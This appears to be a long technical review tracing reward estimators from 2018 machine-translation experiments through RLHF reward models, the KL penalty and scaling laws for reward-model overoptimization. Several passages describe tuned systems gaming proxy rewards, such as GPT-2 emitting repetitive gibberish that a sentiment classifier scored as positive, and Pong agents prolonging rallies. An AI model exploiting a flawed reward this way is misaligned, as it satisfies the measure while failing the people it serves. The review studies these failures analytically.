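The experiment used human ratings to train the estimator but automatic metrics to evaluate the tuned system. METEOR and BEER offer some protection against a quirk of BLEU, but all three metrics compare translations with references, so none of them can show whether the students would have preferred the tuned system. Because the auxiliary data trained the estimator to predict sentence-BLEU, tuning could have moved the system's translations closer to the wording of the references without readers finding them any better.

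In her thesis, Kreutzer acknowledges the mismatch and writes that people would ideally judge each tuned model under the same conditions and with the same interface used to collect the ratings. She considers this infeasible when researchers have to tune or compare many models, particularly because raters vary so much that each comparison needs many judgements.

That objection applies to choosing among dozens of settings, but a final check would have needed to compare only the baseline and the best tuned system. The group had already collected preferences for 400 pairs of translations from 14 students, and a second round of the same size could have compared these two systems. But the students had only slightly preferred the TED-adapted system's translations in the original pairs, although that system scored more than seven BLEU points higher on the test set. They might not have noticed an improvement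 of 1.1 points.

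## Doubts about what the reward contributes, 2019–2021

The experiment that produced the 1.1-point gain on TED talks had no control to isolate the effect of the estimator's scores. In her thesis, Kreutzer similarly criticises earlier work on learning from human feedback for not checking whether another reward, or training without feedback, would have worked just as well. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that reinforcement learning in general hardly improved strong translation systems, and that human judges saw no benefit from the BLEU points Google gained with it in 2016.

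In July 2019, Choshen, Fox and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that tuning may raise BLEU mainly by increasing the probability of words the model already rated most probable. Their explanation did not involve the reward.

### How tuning sharpens a model

REINFORCE can only reinforce words that the model samples, and a trained translation model mostly samples words it already gives high probability. If rewards are never negative, each sample makes the sampled word more probable. The words that were already most probable therefore gain probability early in training, even if a less probable word would be better. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

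A model can become surer of a word it already favors even if every word gets the same reward. Suppose it gives word A a probability of 0.9 and word B a probability of 0.1, and the reward is always 1. REINFORCE raises the raw score of the drawn word and lowers that of the other. If s is the step size, drawing A widens the gap between the two scores by 0.2s, while drawing B narrows it by 1.8s. Since the model draws A nine times as often, the changes cancel out on average. But training rarely visits the same sentence and position more than a few times. In three draws, the chance of getting A every time is 73%, so the model usually becomes surer of A without having learned anything about translation. Gradient clipping, a common technique that caps large updates, could upset the balance further because the rare draws of B cause the largest updates. Choshen and colleagues advise against clipping.

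In a simulation of a single word choice, one update with a constant reward made the model's probability distribution sharper. The average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. The simulation used a vocabulary of 30,715 entries and starting probabilities from a real translation model.

They then gave a reward of 2 to the correct word, 1 to the ten words that were initially most probable, and 0 to all others. After 100,000 updates, the correct word had become the most probable only if it had started second. If it had started below fourth, its probability had hardly changed even after a million updates, roughly the number the researchers estimate for real training. They used a step size about a thousand times larger than usual because smaller ones produced no improvement.

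This matters because real models often rank the right word low. The group's German–English system ranked the reference's next word first at about two thirds of positions, and fourth or lower at about half of the rest. The simulation is pessimistic in one respect, though, because it treats each position separately. A real model uses the same parameters everywhere and can apply what it learns in one sentence to another.

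### The same gain from a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues also tuned the full German–English system, with the following results on news text:

| Reward during tuning | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 30.31 |
| Expected BLEU of the translation | 30.73 |
| Always 1 | 30.72 |

Tuning with the BLEU reward reduced the system's average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82, meaning that its probabilities were more concentrated. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84. When the researchers subtracted a constant to make the expected reward zero, the system stopped learning. In theory this subtraction should speed up learning, and it did in their simulation, so they took the failure as another sign that the gains did not come from the reward.

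The constant reward is a strong control because it contains no information about quality yet reproduced the whole gain. But that gain was only 0.4 points. The system was also tuned on sentences from the same collection as its original training data, so it had little left to learn from a reward. Both 2018 experiments instead adapted a general model to unfamiliar text.

### The reply from Heidelberg and Google

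Samuel Kiegeland of Heidelberg University and Julia Kreutzer, by then at Google, tested both situations in 2021. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tuned two German–English models on TED talks, one originally trained on TED talks and one on general text. The reward was BLEU against the TED references. During tuning, both models received only the scores, although the TED model had already trained on the same references. They ran each method three times and measured sharpening as the rise in the average probability of the most probable word:

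| Tuning on TED talks | TED model: BLEU | TED model: sharpening | General model: BLEU | General model: sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 1% | 20.35 | 115% |
| Self-training | – | – | 20.35 | 99% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 25% | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 17% | 21.58 | 79% |
| BLEU reward, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 30% | 23.82 | 95% |
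| BLEU reward, rescaled | 34.30 | 24% | 23.50 | 88% |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 28% | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 33% | 27.08 | 104% |
| Training on TED references | – | – | 29.38 | 25% |

For the general model, the constant reward caused the most sharpening but no improvement. BLEU fell during these runs, so the unchanged score of 20.35 is probably that of the model before tuning. A learning rate ten times lower prevented the drop but added only 0.09 points, and self-training did no better.

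The paper's appendix also shows that both models became much more confident in their choices. The average probability of the reference's words fell by 0.12 with the constant reward but rose by about 0.10 with the BLEU reward.

Allowing negative rewards helped most. Rescaling the rewards in each batch to between −0.5 and 0.5 added almost one BLEU point to plain REINFORCE, and subtracting the running average reward added almost two. The second gain contradicts the finding by Choshen and colleagues that subtracting the average stopped learning.

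Minimum risk training gained the most. It draws five translations of a sentence and rescales their probabilities so that raising one lowers the others. Choshen and colleagues had proved that this method does not, in general, maximise the expected reward. In their counterexample it settles on a parameter value of about 0.295 instead of the best value, 0.25, but this lowers the expected reward only from 0.5625 to about 0.560. The method needs five scores per sentence, which is impractical with human raters but easy with an estimator.

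Temperature affected the two models differently. In the TED model, a higher temperature moved more of the reference's words out of the lowest ranks, which Choshen and colleagues had thought nearly impossible, but it did not raise BLEU. The general model did better at a lower temperature, presumably because its less probable translations of unfamiliar text were mostly bad. This supports the use of a low temperature in the 800-translation experiment, though that experiment used 0.5, well below any value tested here.

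### How far the counter-evidence reaches

The results for the general model show that sharpening alone does not explain large gains on new material, but they do not explain the original finding on familiar material. In the TED model, the constant reward hardly sharpened the distribution, with a rise of 1% compared with 25% for the BLEU reward, so that run could not show whether sharpening would have improved the model. The two groups also used different data, networks and learning rates, any of which might explain why a constant reward gained 0.4 points for the Jerusalem group and nothing for the Heidelberg group.

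Later work supported part of the original argument. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared models with target vocabularies of 1,000 entries and of 17,000 to 31,000 entries. On average, reinforcement learning gained over one BLEU point more with the small vocabulary, where it also moved more probability to higher-ranked words. Limited exploration evidently hindered reinforcement learning, even if it did not make the reward irrelevant.

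The more important limitation for reward estimators is that Kiegeland and Kreutzer used true BLEU scores as the reward. These scores had no noise, depended on references and matched the metric in the final test. The general model was also small and started from a low score, which left plenty of room for improvement. The experiment showed that REINFORCE can use a good reward, but it did not test whether a poor estimator provides one.

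### A control for a weak estimator

The estimator in the 800-translation experiment had a rank correlation of only −0.22 with TER. Its score can be split into a part that follows translation quality and a part that does not. The part that follows quality steers the model towards better translations. The rest makes the updates more erratic if it is random, or steers the model towards the estimator's mistakes if it is systematic. Sharpening can happen even when the score follows quality poorly, so it could account for a larger share of the gain when the estimator is weak.

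The formula that Kreutzer and colleagues printed, which weights each sample by its probability p as well as its reward, could also cause sharpening more directly. If all translations of a sentence have the same reward c after the running average has been subtracted, the expected update is proportional to

c · Σ p² ∇ log p = c · Σ p ∇p = (c/2) · ∇ Σ p²

where the sums cover all possible translations and p is the probability at the sampling temperature. Σ p² is the chance that two random draws produce the same translation, and it grows as the model becomes sharper. With ordinary REINFORCE, the expected update would be zero. If the code followed the printed formula, tuning would have sharpened the model on sentences that the estimator scored above average and flattened it on those below. The net effect on BLEU is hard to predict.

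Even so, sharpening is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The same tuning procedure improved the model far more with true scores than with the estimator, so the reward did affect the result. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also adapted a general German–English model to TED talks, and neither a constant reward nor self-training added more than about 0.1 points. Their model and sampling settings were different, however, so this is only indirect evidence about the estimator.

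A constant reward would not work as a control in the 800-translation experiment, because the researchers subtracted the running average of past rewards from each new reward. If every reward is 1, the average is also 1 and the difference is zero. The model would never change, and its BLEU score would stay at 27.0 whether or not sharpening contributed to the original gain.

A better control would randomly shuffle the estimator's scores among the five translations of each sentence. This would remove only the link between a translation and its score, preserving the source sentences, the temperature, the spread of the rewards and the average reward for each sentence. The difference in BLEU between the normal and shuffled runs would measure what the estimator's ranking contributed. The eBay experiment used shuffled ratings as the same kind of control for direct learning. But shuffling the scores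 would not separate the contribution of the students' ratings from that of the auxiliary data.

Recent work on general language models suggests that researchers have to run such a control on the system in question, because the effect of an uninformative reward can differ between experiments. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different stages of its original training, on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the results differed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards on a broad range of prompts increased entropy, the opposite of sharpening, and badly damaged a model's abilities.

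### How the Heidelberg group judged its method

Stefan Riezler defended estimators in an essay for Heidelberg University in July 2019, the same month as the criticism from Jerusalem. He argued that predicting human ratings is "arguably" a simpler problem than learning to translate from them, and that a trained estimator can then provide unlimited feedback. In his view, the 800-translation experiment solved three recognised problems of reinforcement learning at once: few examples, a huge number of possible outputs and the lack of a defined reward. That claim is too strong, because the gain was about one BLEU point and the experiment lacked the controls needed to attribute it to the ratings.

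In her thesis, submitted in January 2020, Kreutzer is confident about estimators but more sceptical about reinforcement learning as a whole. She concludes that estimators had helped "crucially" to reduce noise. But she lists the strength of ordinary supervised training as a limitation of her approach, and writes that companies may find it safer to use ratings to assess a system and select data for retraining. In one of her simulations, she adapted a general model to books. Self-training on the model's own translations raised its score from 14.19 to 14.73 BLEU, and using simulated error markings raised it to 14.74, so the feedback added almost nothing.

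By November 2020, whether reward estimators reduce noise had become an open question. In their paper on offline reinforcement learning, Kreutzer and colleagues still describe learning an estimator first as promising, but write that the risk of bias and the possible reduction in noise are "yet to be quantified". The paper cites Choshen and colleagues only on the benefits of pretraining and does not discuss their constant-reward result.

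The group had meanwhile turned to more detailed feedback. In a study described in Kreutzer's thesis, annotators marked the wrong words in a translation instead of rating or correcting the whole sentence. Marking took much less effort than correcting and still significantly improved an English–German system on TED talks. With the errors marked, the system did not have to infer from a single score which words were wrong.

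## Reward models in RLHF, 2017–2022: similarities and differences

While the Heidelberg group was turning from ratings to error markings, researchers at OpenAI were building the method now known as RLHF. It has the same outline as the 2018 translation experiments but uses a general language model instead of a translation model. OpenAI published a first version for text in September 2019, more than a year after the translation papers. But the translation researchers had not invented the separate reward model either, and OpenAI did not credit them with any part of the method in its papers.

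### Robots and video games, 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one. A neural network, which the paper also calls r̂, learned to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. The network and the agent trained at the same time, so people kept judging new clips as the agent improved.

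In eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task came close to those trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were harder. The agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

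A system called TAMER learned a reward function from human feedback in 2009. Christiano and colleagues write that the basic approach in their 2017 paper follows papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Their new contribution was making the idea work with deep networks and complex behaviour.

In the paper on the 800 translations, Kreutzer and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues for the pairwise loss they use. They name two differences: their own ratings came from a fixed log, and earlier work had not systematically studied how the reliability of human feedback affects the trained system. In his 2019 essay for Heidelberg University, Riezler adds that earlier researchers used human feedback to speed up learning, whereas in translation there is no other reward to learn from. The backflips are a counterexample, since they were also learned without another reward. A clearer difference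 is that the robots and game players began with random behaviour, while the translation models had already learned from millions of references.

Christiano and colleagues took more precautions against overfitting than the translation researchers did. They trained three networks and averaged their predictions. For each network, they held back about 37% of the comparisons and adjusted a penalty on large parameters until the loss on the held-back data was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected overfitting in their estimators but did not report how held-back loss compared with training loss.

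"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces how much a single careless answer distorts the network. Suppose the network gives the first clip a 99% chance of winning, and the person picks the second. The ordinary loss is −log 0.01 = 4.6. With the 10% assumption, the predicted chance of that answer rises to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.059, and the loss falls to 2.8.

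In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The researchers measured this overoptimization against the true reward almost a year before the eBay experiment.

Both translation experiments used the arrangement that failed here, collecting every rating before tuning. The danger was probably smaller for them because a translation model that already produces reasonable output needs to change less. An agent that starts from random play changes completely during training, so its early clips show almost none of its later behavior.

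### Summaries, 2019–2020

Two groups applied reward models to summaries in September 2019. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019) trained theirs on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. Of the RLHF papers discussed here, theirs is closest to the 800-translation experiment, because its reward model was also trained on a small set of ratings. Unlike that experiment, it had people evaluate the tuned system's output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that people preferred this system's summaries to those of a system tuned on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference much as BLEU does.

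The other group worked at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters trained on web text. They showed people four outputs for the same input and asked for the best one. If y_b is the chosen output, the loss is

−log [ exp r(y_b) / Σ_i exp r(y_i) ]

where the sum covers all four outputs. With two outputs instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model was itself a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer. To avoid overfitting, it saw each human choice only once.

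The first tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 human choices per task, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to GPT-2's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

Summarization needed more data and exposed a problem with the labels. With 60,000 human choices, people preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This worried Ziegler and colleagues because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. They suspected that some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. On the Reddit task, a labeler and a researcher picked the same summary out of four only 38%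 of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% by chance.

It was unclear from the eBay log whether the shoppers' ratings were noisy or measured the wrong thing. Here the labels were informative enough to train on, but they measured something other than what the researchers wanted. The researchers could not have discovered this by asking the same labelers to judge the final system, and Ziegler and colleagues warn against relying on that check. The 800-translation experiment had no human evaluation, and one would therefore have been most useful with different raters, or with raters whose judgements had been checked.

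Stiennon and colleagues put much more work into the labels. They trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers. On one subset of the data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The final dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. People preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on reference summaries. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the procedure from summaries to general instructions with InstructGPT.

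Labelers spent thousands of hours on the summary experiment, time they could have used to write good summaries for supervised training. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that training on such summaries would have been the fair baseline, but they left it out because they considered it too expensive. The same kind of comparison would also have been useful in the translation work.

### Comparing the components

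The main components of the five systems were:

| | Robots and games, 2017 | eBay titles, early 2018 | TED talks, mid-2018 | GPT-2 text, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | About 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 titles | About 16,000 ratings of 800 translations, or up to 7,000 preferences between 400 pairs | 5,000 choices per style, 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 comparisons |
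| Loss | Bradley–Terry | Squared error | Squared error or Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry extended to four options | Bradley–Terry |
| Reward network | New, three averaged | New, with word vectors from the translation model | New, with word vectors learned from general text | Pretrained language model | Pretrained language model |
| New judgements during tuning | Continuously | None | None | Continuously, or none | In batches |
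| Limit on drift | Fresh comparisons | No explicit limit | Sampling temperature of 0.5 | KL penalty | KL penalty |
| Final evaluation | True reward | BLEU and TER | BLEU, METEOR and BEER | Human judges and ROUGE | Human judges |

Pretraining probably made the biggest difference. A network cannot learn both a language and a standard of quality from a few hundred or a few thousand labels. Kreutzer and colleagues supplemented their human ratings with 90,000 translations scored by sentence-BLEU, which also biased their estimator towards BLEU. OpenAI's reward models started as language models already trained on enormous amounts of text, so they did not need an automatic score as a substitute for human labels.

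Tests with altered text show the difference. When Kreutzer scrambled the words of every translated title, the eBay estimator's average score fell by 0.6 points out of 100. Stiennon and colleagues made a much subtler change, swapping the roles of the people in reference summaries, and their larger reward model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. They also asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. The model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. The model was biased towards longer summaries, however. When the edits made a summary shorter, it favoured the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

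The number of labels mattered too. Ziegler and colleagues simulated the human labelers with a sentiment classifier, so they knew the true reward. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, tuning against the reward model worked nearly as well as tuning on the true reward. In the corresponding translation simulation, an estimator trained on 800 clean labels and the auxiliary data gave only 22% of the gain from true scores. Translation quality is surely harder to predict than sentiment, but 800 labels also look very few by comparison.

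The two groups also collected labels differently. In the Heidelberg work, each translation received about 16 ratings from students, whereas Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI usually collected one judgement per comparison and covered more text. Taking the majority of three labelers would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but tripled the cost per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Removing labelers with low agreement did not help, and removing low-confidence judgements made the model worse. In the 800-translation experiment, dropping half of the raters had likewise left BLEU unchanged.

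Kreutzer and colleagues recommended 5-point ratings over preferences, while the RLHF researchers chose comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robot tasks, although neither was consistently better on Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but their labelers used the scale differently from one another and shifted their standards as the model's outputs improved. If many ratings clustered on a few values, workers could also have fooled the quality checks with simple strategies.

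The designs explain much of this disagreement. All 16 Heidelberg students rated the same 800 translations, so the researchers could standardise each person's ratings. The collection also never changed, so improving outputs could not shift anyone's standards. A project that hires many labelers and keeps sending them new outputs has neither advantage. The preference for ratings in the translation study may therefore hold only for small, fixed collections.

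### The KL penalty

OpenAI's reward models are accurate only for text similar to what the labelers judged, so tuning must not carry the language model too far from it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. In the notation used for translation, with p_θ for the model being tuned and p_0 for a frozen copy of the starting model, the full reward is

R(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − β · log [ p_θ(y|x) / p_0(y|x) ]

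The logarithm is positive when tuning has made an output more probable and negative when less probable. Its average over outputs sampled from the tuned model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

For a given reward model, the best distribution under this penalty is proportional to p_0(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β). The invented bicycle lock example from the eBay experiment shows the penalty's effect. The starting system gave the correct translation A a probability of 0.7 and the faulty translation B a probability of 0.3, but the estimator assigned B a slightly higher reward, 0.56 compared with 0.53 for A. Without a penalty, maximising the estimated reward gives B a probability of 1 and lowers the true quality from 0.69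 to 0.2. With β = 0.1, the odds of B grow only by a factor of exp(0.03/0.1) = 1.35, so its probability rises to 0.37 and the true quality falls only to 0.64.

The penalty limits the damage from a wrong estimate but does not correct the estimate. If the estimator overrated B by 0.5 instead of 0.03, the factor would be exp(5) = 148, and B would reach a probability of more than 98% despite the penalty. A larger β would prevent this but would also limit real improvements.

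When Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on a sentiment classifier's score without any penalty, the model learned to answer every prompt with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this text as 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for varied output just produced a different kind of gibberish.

Kreutzer and colleagues had the same concern in 2018 but relied on a low sampling temperature, which acts only on the current model, whereas the KL penalty compares the current model with the original. Suppose tuning has raised a wrong word's probability from 0.3 to 0.7 and lowered the correct word's from 0.7 to 0.3. A low temperature makes the model draw the wrong word even more often. The KL penalty lowers the reward for each draw of the wrong word by β · log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85β and raises it by the same amount for each draw of the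 correct word. The penalty pulls the model back more strongly the further it drifts from the original.

The penalty also discourages the sharpening that Choshen and colleagues had criticised. If a model puts all its probability on an output that originally had a probability of 0.01, the penalty is β · log 100 ≈ 4.6β per sample.

Low temperature and a KL penalty can work together. Ziegler and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.5 for summaries of news articles, but they applied it to GPT-2 before tuning and treated the result as the starting model. The reference model for the KL penalty therefore already included the temperature, which could not amplify later mistakes.

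Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI credit the KL penalty to Jaques and colleagues, who had used KL control to tune sequence generators in 2017, before either translation experiment. The penalty probably would not have made the eBay system succeed. It could have kept the tuned model close to the baseline, but the estimator's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the ratings, so there was little to gain from tuning against it, however far the model moved. The penalty might have been more useful in the TED experiment, where the researchers used reference translations to decide when to stop tuning.

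### What the papers cite

The citations suggest that the translation experiments and RLHF for text developed mostly in parallel from a common source. Christiano, Brown and Amodei worked on both the 2017 paper on games and the 2019 paper on GPT-2, and six people worked on both the GPT-2 paper and the 2020 paper on summarization. The Heidelberg group was separate from these researchers but also drew on the 2017 paper.

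Ziegler and colleagues cite the 800-translation paper in their survey of earlier work, among experiments that use human evaluations as rewards. They describe it as "off-policy reward learning for translation", meaning that the ratings came from a fixed log. They also mention the simulated rating noise of Nguyen and colleagues. However, they credit other work for their own method. The human choices follow Christiano and colleagues, the KL penalty follows Jaques and colleagues, and the design of the reward model follows earlier work on pretrained language models.

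In a list of fields that had used human feedback as a reward, Stiennon and colleagues cite two translation papers: the eBay experiment, whose star ratings produced no improvement, and an actor-critic system by Bahdanau and colleagues that learned from simulated rewards rather than from people. They do not cite the 800-translation paper, which reported a gain. They also name machine translation as a field where their method could be applied.

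Böhm and colleagues list both the 800-translation paper and the Heidelberg group's 2017 simulation study in their references. They also trained on a small set of ratings, so they are the most likely case of direct influence, but the reference list alone doesn't prove that they took anything from the translation work.

Citations record only the influences researchers chose to acknowledge, so they cannot rule out informal influence. Still, every component that distinguishes OpenAI's method from the 2018 estimators has another documented origin. The translation work was an early example of training a reward model on human judgements of generated text and tuning a text generator against it, as RLHF later did. Both groups also concluded that poor labels had held back their first attempts. The Heidelberg group moved from uncontrolled star ratings to a small study with selected raters, and OpenAI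 later moved from loosely supervised labelers to closely trained ones.

### Human preference against optimisation strength

The eBay experiment had shown overoptimization only at the end of tuning and only with automatic scores. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to measure how it develops. They tuned several copies of a summarisation model against the same reward model, using a different β for each. A smaller β let a copy drift further from the starting model. The KL divergence was 3.8 at β = 0.10 and 19.0 at β = 0.05. Labelers then compared each copy's summaries with the human-written references.

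With light tuning, people liked the summaries better than before. As tuning got stronger, their preference fell further below what the reward model predicted. At the strongest tuning, which included a copy with a KL divergence of 250, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. The researchers stopped at a divergence of 14 for their final model, which had 6.7 billion parameters.

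Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model in this test on about 47,000 comparisons, and quality still declined after enough tuning against it. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when the dataset isn't tiny and the estimator is stronger than eBay's. A better reward model allows more useful tuning before quality declines.

One remedy was to collect new labels. For the final reward model, the researchers added more than 8,000 comparisons in which both summaries came from a system already tuned against the previous reward model. Labelers could then mark down faults that the earlier model had rewarded. The translation researchers worked from fixed logs, so they could not do this.

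The experiment also gives a reason to distrust automatic scores after tuning. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on reference summaries. For summaries from models tuned with human feedback, the match fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The 800-translation experiment may have a similar problem because it evaluated a tuned system with BLEU and two other reference-based metrics, though BLEU is a different score for a different task.

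### A fitted law for overoptimization

Measuring such curves with people is expensive because each point needs many comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) replaced the people with a "gold-standard" reward model. This model labelled the training data for smaller "proxy" reward models and measured the true quality of the tuned systems. The translation simulations of 2016 and 2017 had used sentence-BLEU for both purposes.

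The gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score was

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy model. (The original formula calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.) The first constant describes how quickly tuning improves quality at the beginning, and the second how strongly the proxy's errors take over later.

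The derivative, a − b − b · log d, is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain peaks at b · d. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far out. In terms of KL divergence, a system therefore loses all its gain at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence of the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, quality peaks at a divergence of 20 with a gain of 1.79, and the gain falls to zero at a divergence of 148. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.35, the peak moves to a divergence of 41 and the gain there rises to 2.24. A modest improvement in the reward model can thus double the divergence at which quality peaks while raising the maximum gain by only a quarter.

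Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy model and the amount of its training data. The law's constants changed in a regular way with model size, but they wrote that the effect of data size was "not as cleanly described". This makes the law hard to apply to the translation experiments, where a shortage of ratings was one of the main problems. An estimator trained on 800 translations would probably have an early peak, but the law does not predict where. Neither translation paper reports how far tuning moved the model in KL divergence, so their results cannot be placed on such a curve.

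*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later extended the law to methods that tune a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, much as earlier work in translation had learned directly from logged ratings. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula, so overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because a quadratic function of d fitted the results about equally well.

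The question of data size was still open in September 2026. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the 2022 study as its closest empirical predecessor and notes that the earlier study found no explicit law for the number of preferences. The 2026 paper aims to quantify how much overoptimization limits a system's achievable performance, and leaves accurate scaling laws to later work.

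## Estimators trained on large collections of translation ratings, 2020–2026

The shortage of ratings that limited the 2018 estimators eased because translation researchers were already collecting ratings for the yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). People judge the output of the competing systems, and researchers pooled these judgements to train automatic metrics, including COMET, BLEURT and MetricX. These metrics predict how people would rate a translation, as reward estimators do, and by 2023 several groups were using them as rewards.

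### A pretrained encoder and pooled ratings

A learned metric starts from a language model already trained on text in many languages. MetricX, for example, builds on mT5, which was trained on text in 101 languages (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026, *Mending the Holes*). The language model turns the source sentence and the translation into vectors that reflect their meaning, and a final layer turns these vectors into one predicted rating. Developers then train the whole network on human ratings. As with OpenAI's reward models, the network already has knowledge of language from pretraining, so it mainly uses the ratings to learn how people judge errors.

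The ratings come in two forms. A Direct Assessment is one overall score for a translation, like the students' 5-point ratings but on a finer scale. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error and its severity, and the weighted errors add up to a penalty. MetricX predicts such a penalty, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst.

COMET and BLEURT need a reference to compare the translation with. COMET-QE and CometKiwi are quality estimation (QE) models, which use only the source and the translation, as the 2018 estimators did. MetricX, xCOMET and UniTE work with or without a reference.

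The pool of ratings is much larger than the 2018 collection. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 evaluation covered 11 language pairs, with 11 to 19 systems each. If people rated just 300 sentences from each system, that year alone would supply 36,000 to 63,000 rated translations.

Agreement with people is harder to compare, because nobody tested the 2018 estimators on held-back human ratings. Pombal and colleagues measured it for the newer metrics on the 2024 data. For ranking two whole systems, COMET scored 0.83 on a measure where 1 means full agreement with human rankings, while the overlap metric chrF scored 0.60. The learned metrics had a much smaller advantage in ranking two translations of the same sentence, which is the task that matters for tuning. COMET matched the human judgement in 49.6% of cases, CometKiwi in 47.2% and chrF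 in 45.5%. These figures are below 50% partly because a metric had to give two translations exactly the same score whenever people did. The test was also unusually hard, since every comparison included a system that had used COMET to choose its output.

### Learned metrics as rewards and as selectors

In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) compared three uses of such metrics: selecting training data, supplying rewards and choosing among finished translations. Their translation model was T5-Large, a general pretrained text model. To select training data, they scored millions of noisy sentence pairs with COMET-QE and kept the best 500,000 for English–German and 300,000 for English–French. They then tuned the model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model.

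For the third use, the system produces 100 candidate translations of each sentence. In simple reranking, it outputs the candidate that a QE model scores highest. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses a reference-based metric to compare each candidate with the others, which serve as references, and outputs the candidate with the highest average similarity. For example, if candidates A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.4, the averages are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so the system outputs A.

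These were some of the results:

| | German: BLEU | German: COMET-QE | German: BLEURT | French: BLEU | French: COMET-QE | French: BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all sentence pairs | 35.04 | 39.5 | 74.7 | 31.49 | 5.3 | 66.2 |
| Trained on selected pairs | 35.45 | 42.0 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 13.5 | 68.1 |
| Then tuned with BLEU as reward | 35.55 | 45.0 | 76.1 | 36.26 | 17.5 | 67.7 |
| Then tuned with COMET-QE as reward | 35.96 | 44.7 | 75.9 | 36.25 | 17.7 | 68.1 |
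| Selected pairs, reranking with COMET-QE | 31.46 | 53.8 | 75.9 | 29.99 | 39.1 | 66.2 |
| Selected pairs, MBR with COMET | 33.58 | 47.9 | 76.5 | 34.89 | 27.0 | 69.8 |

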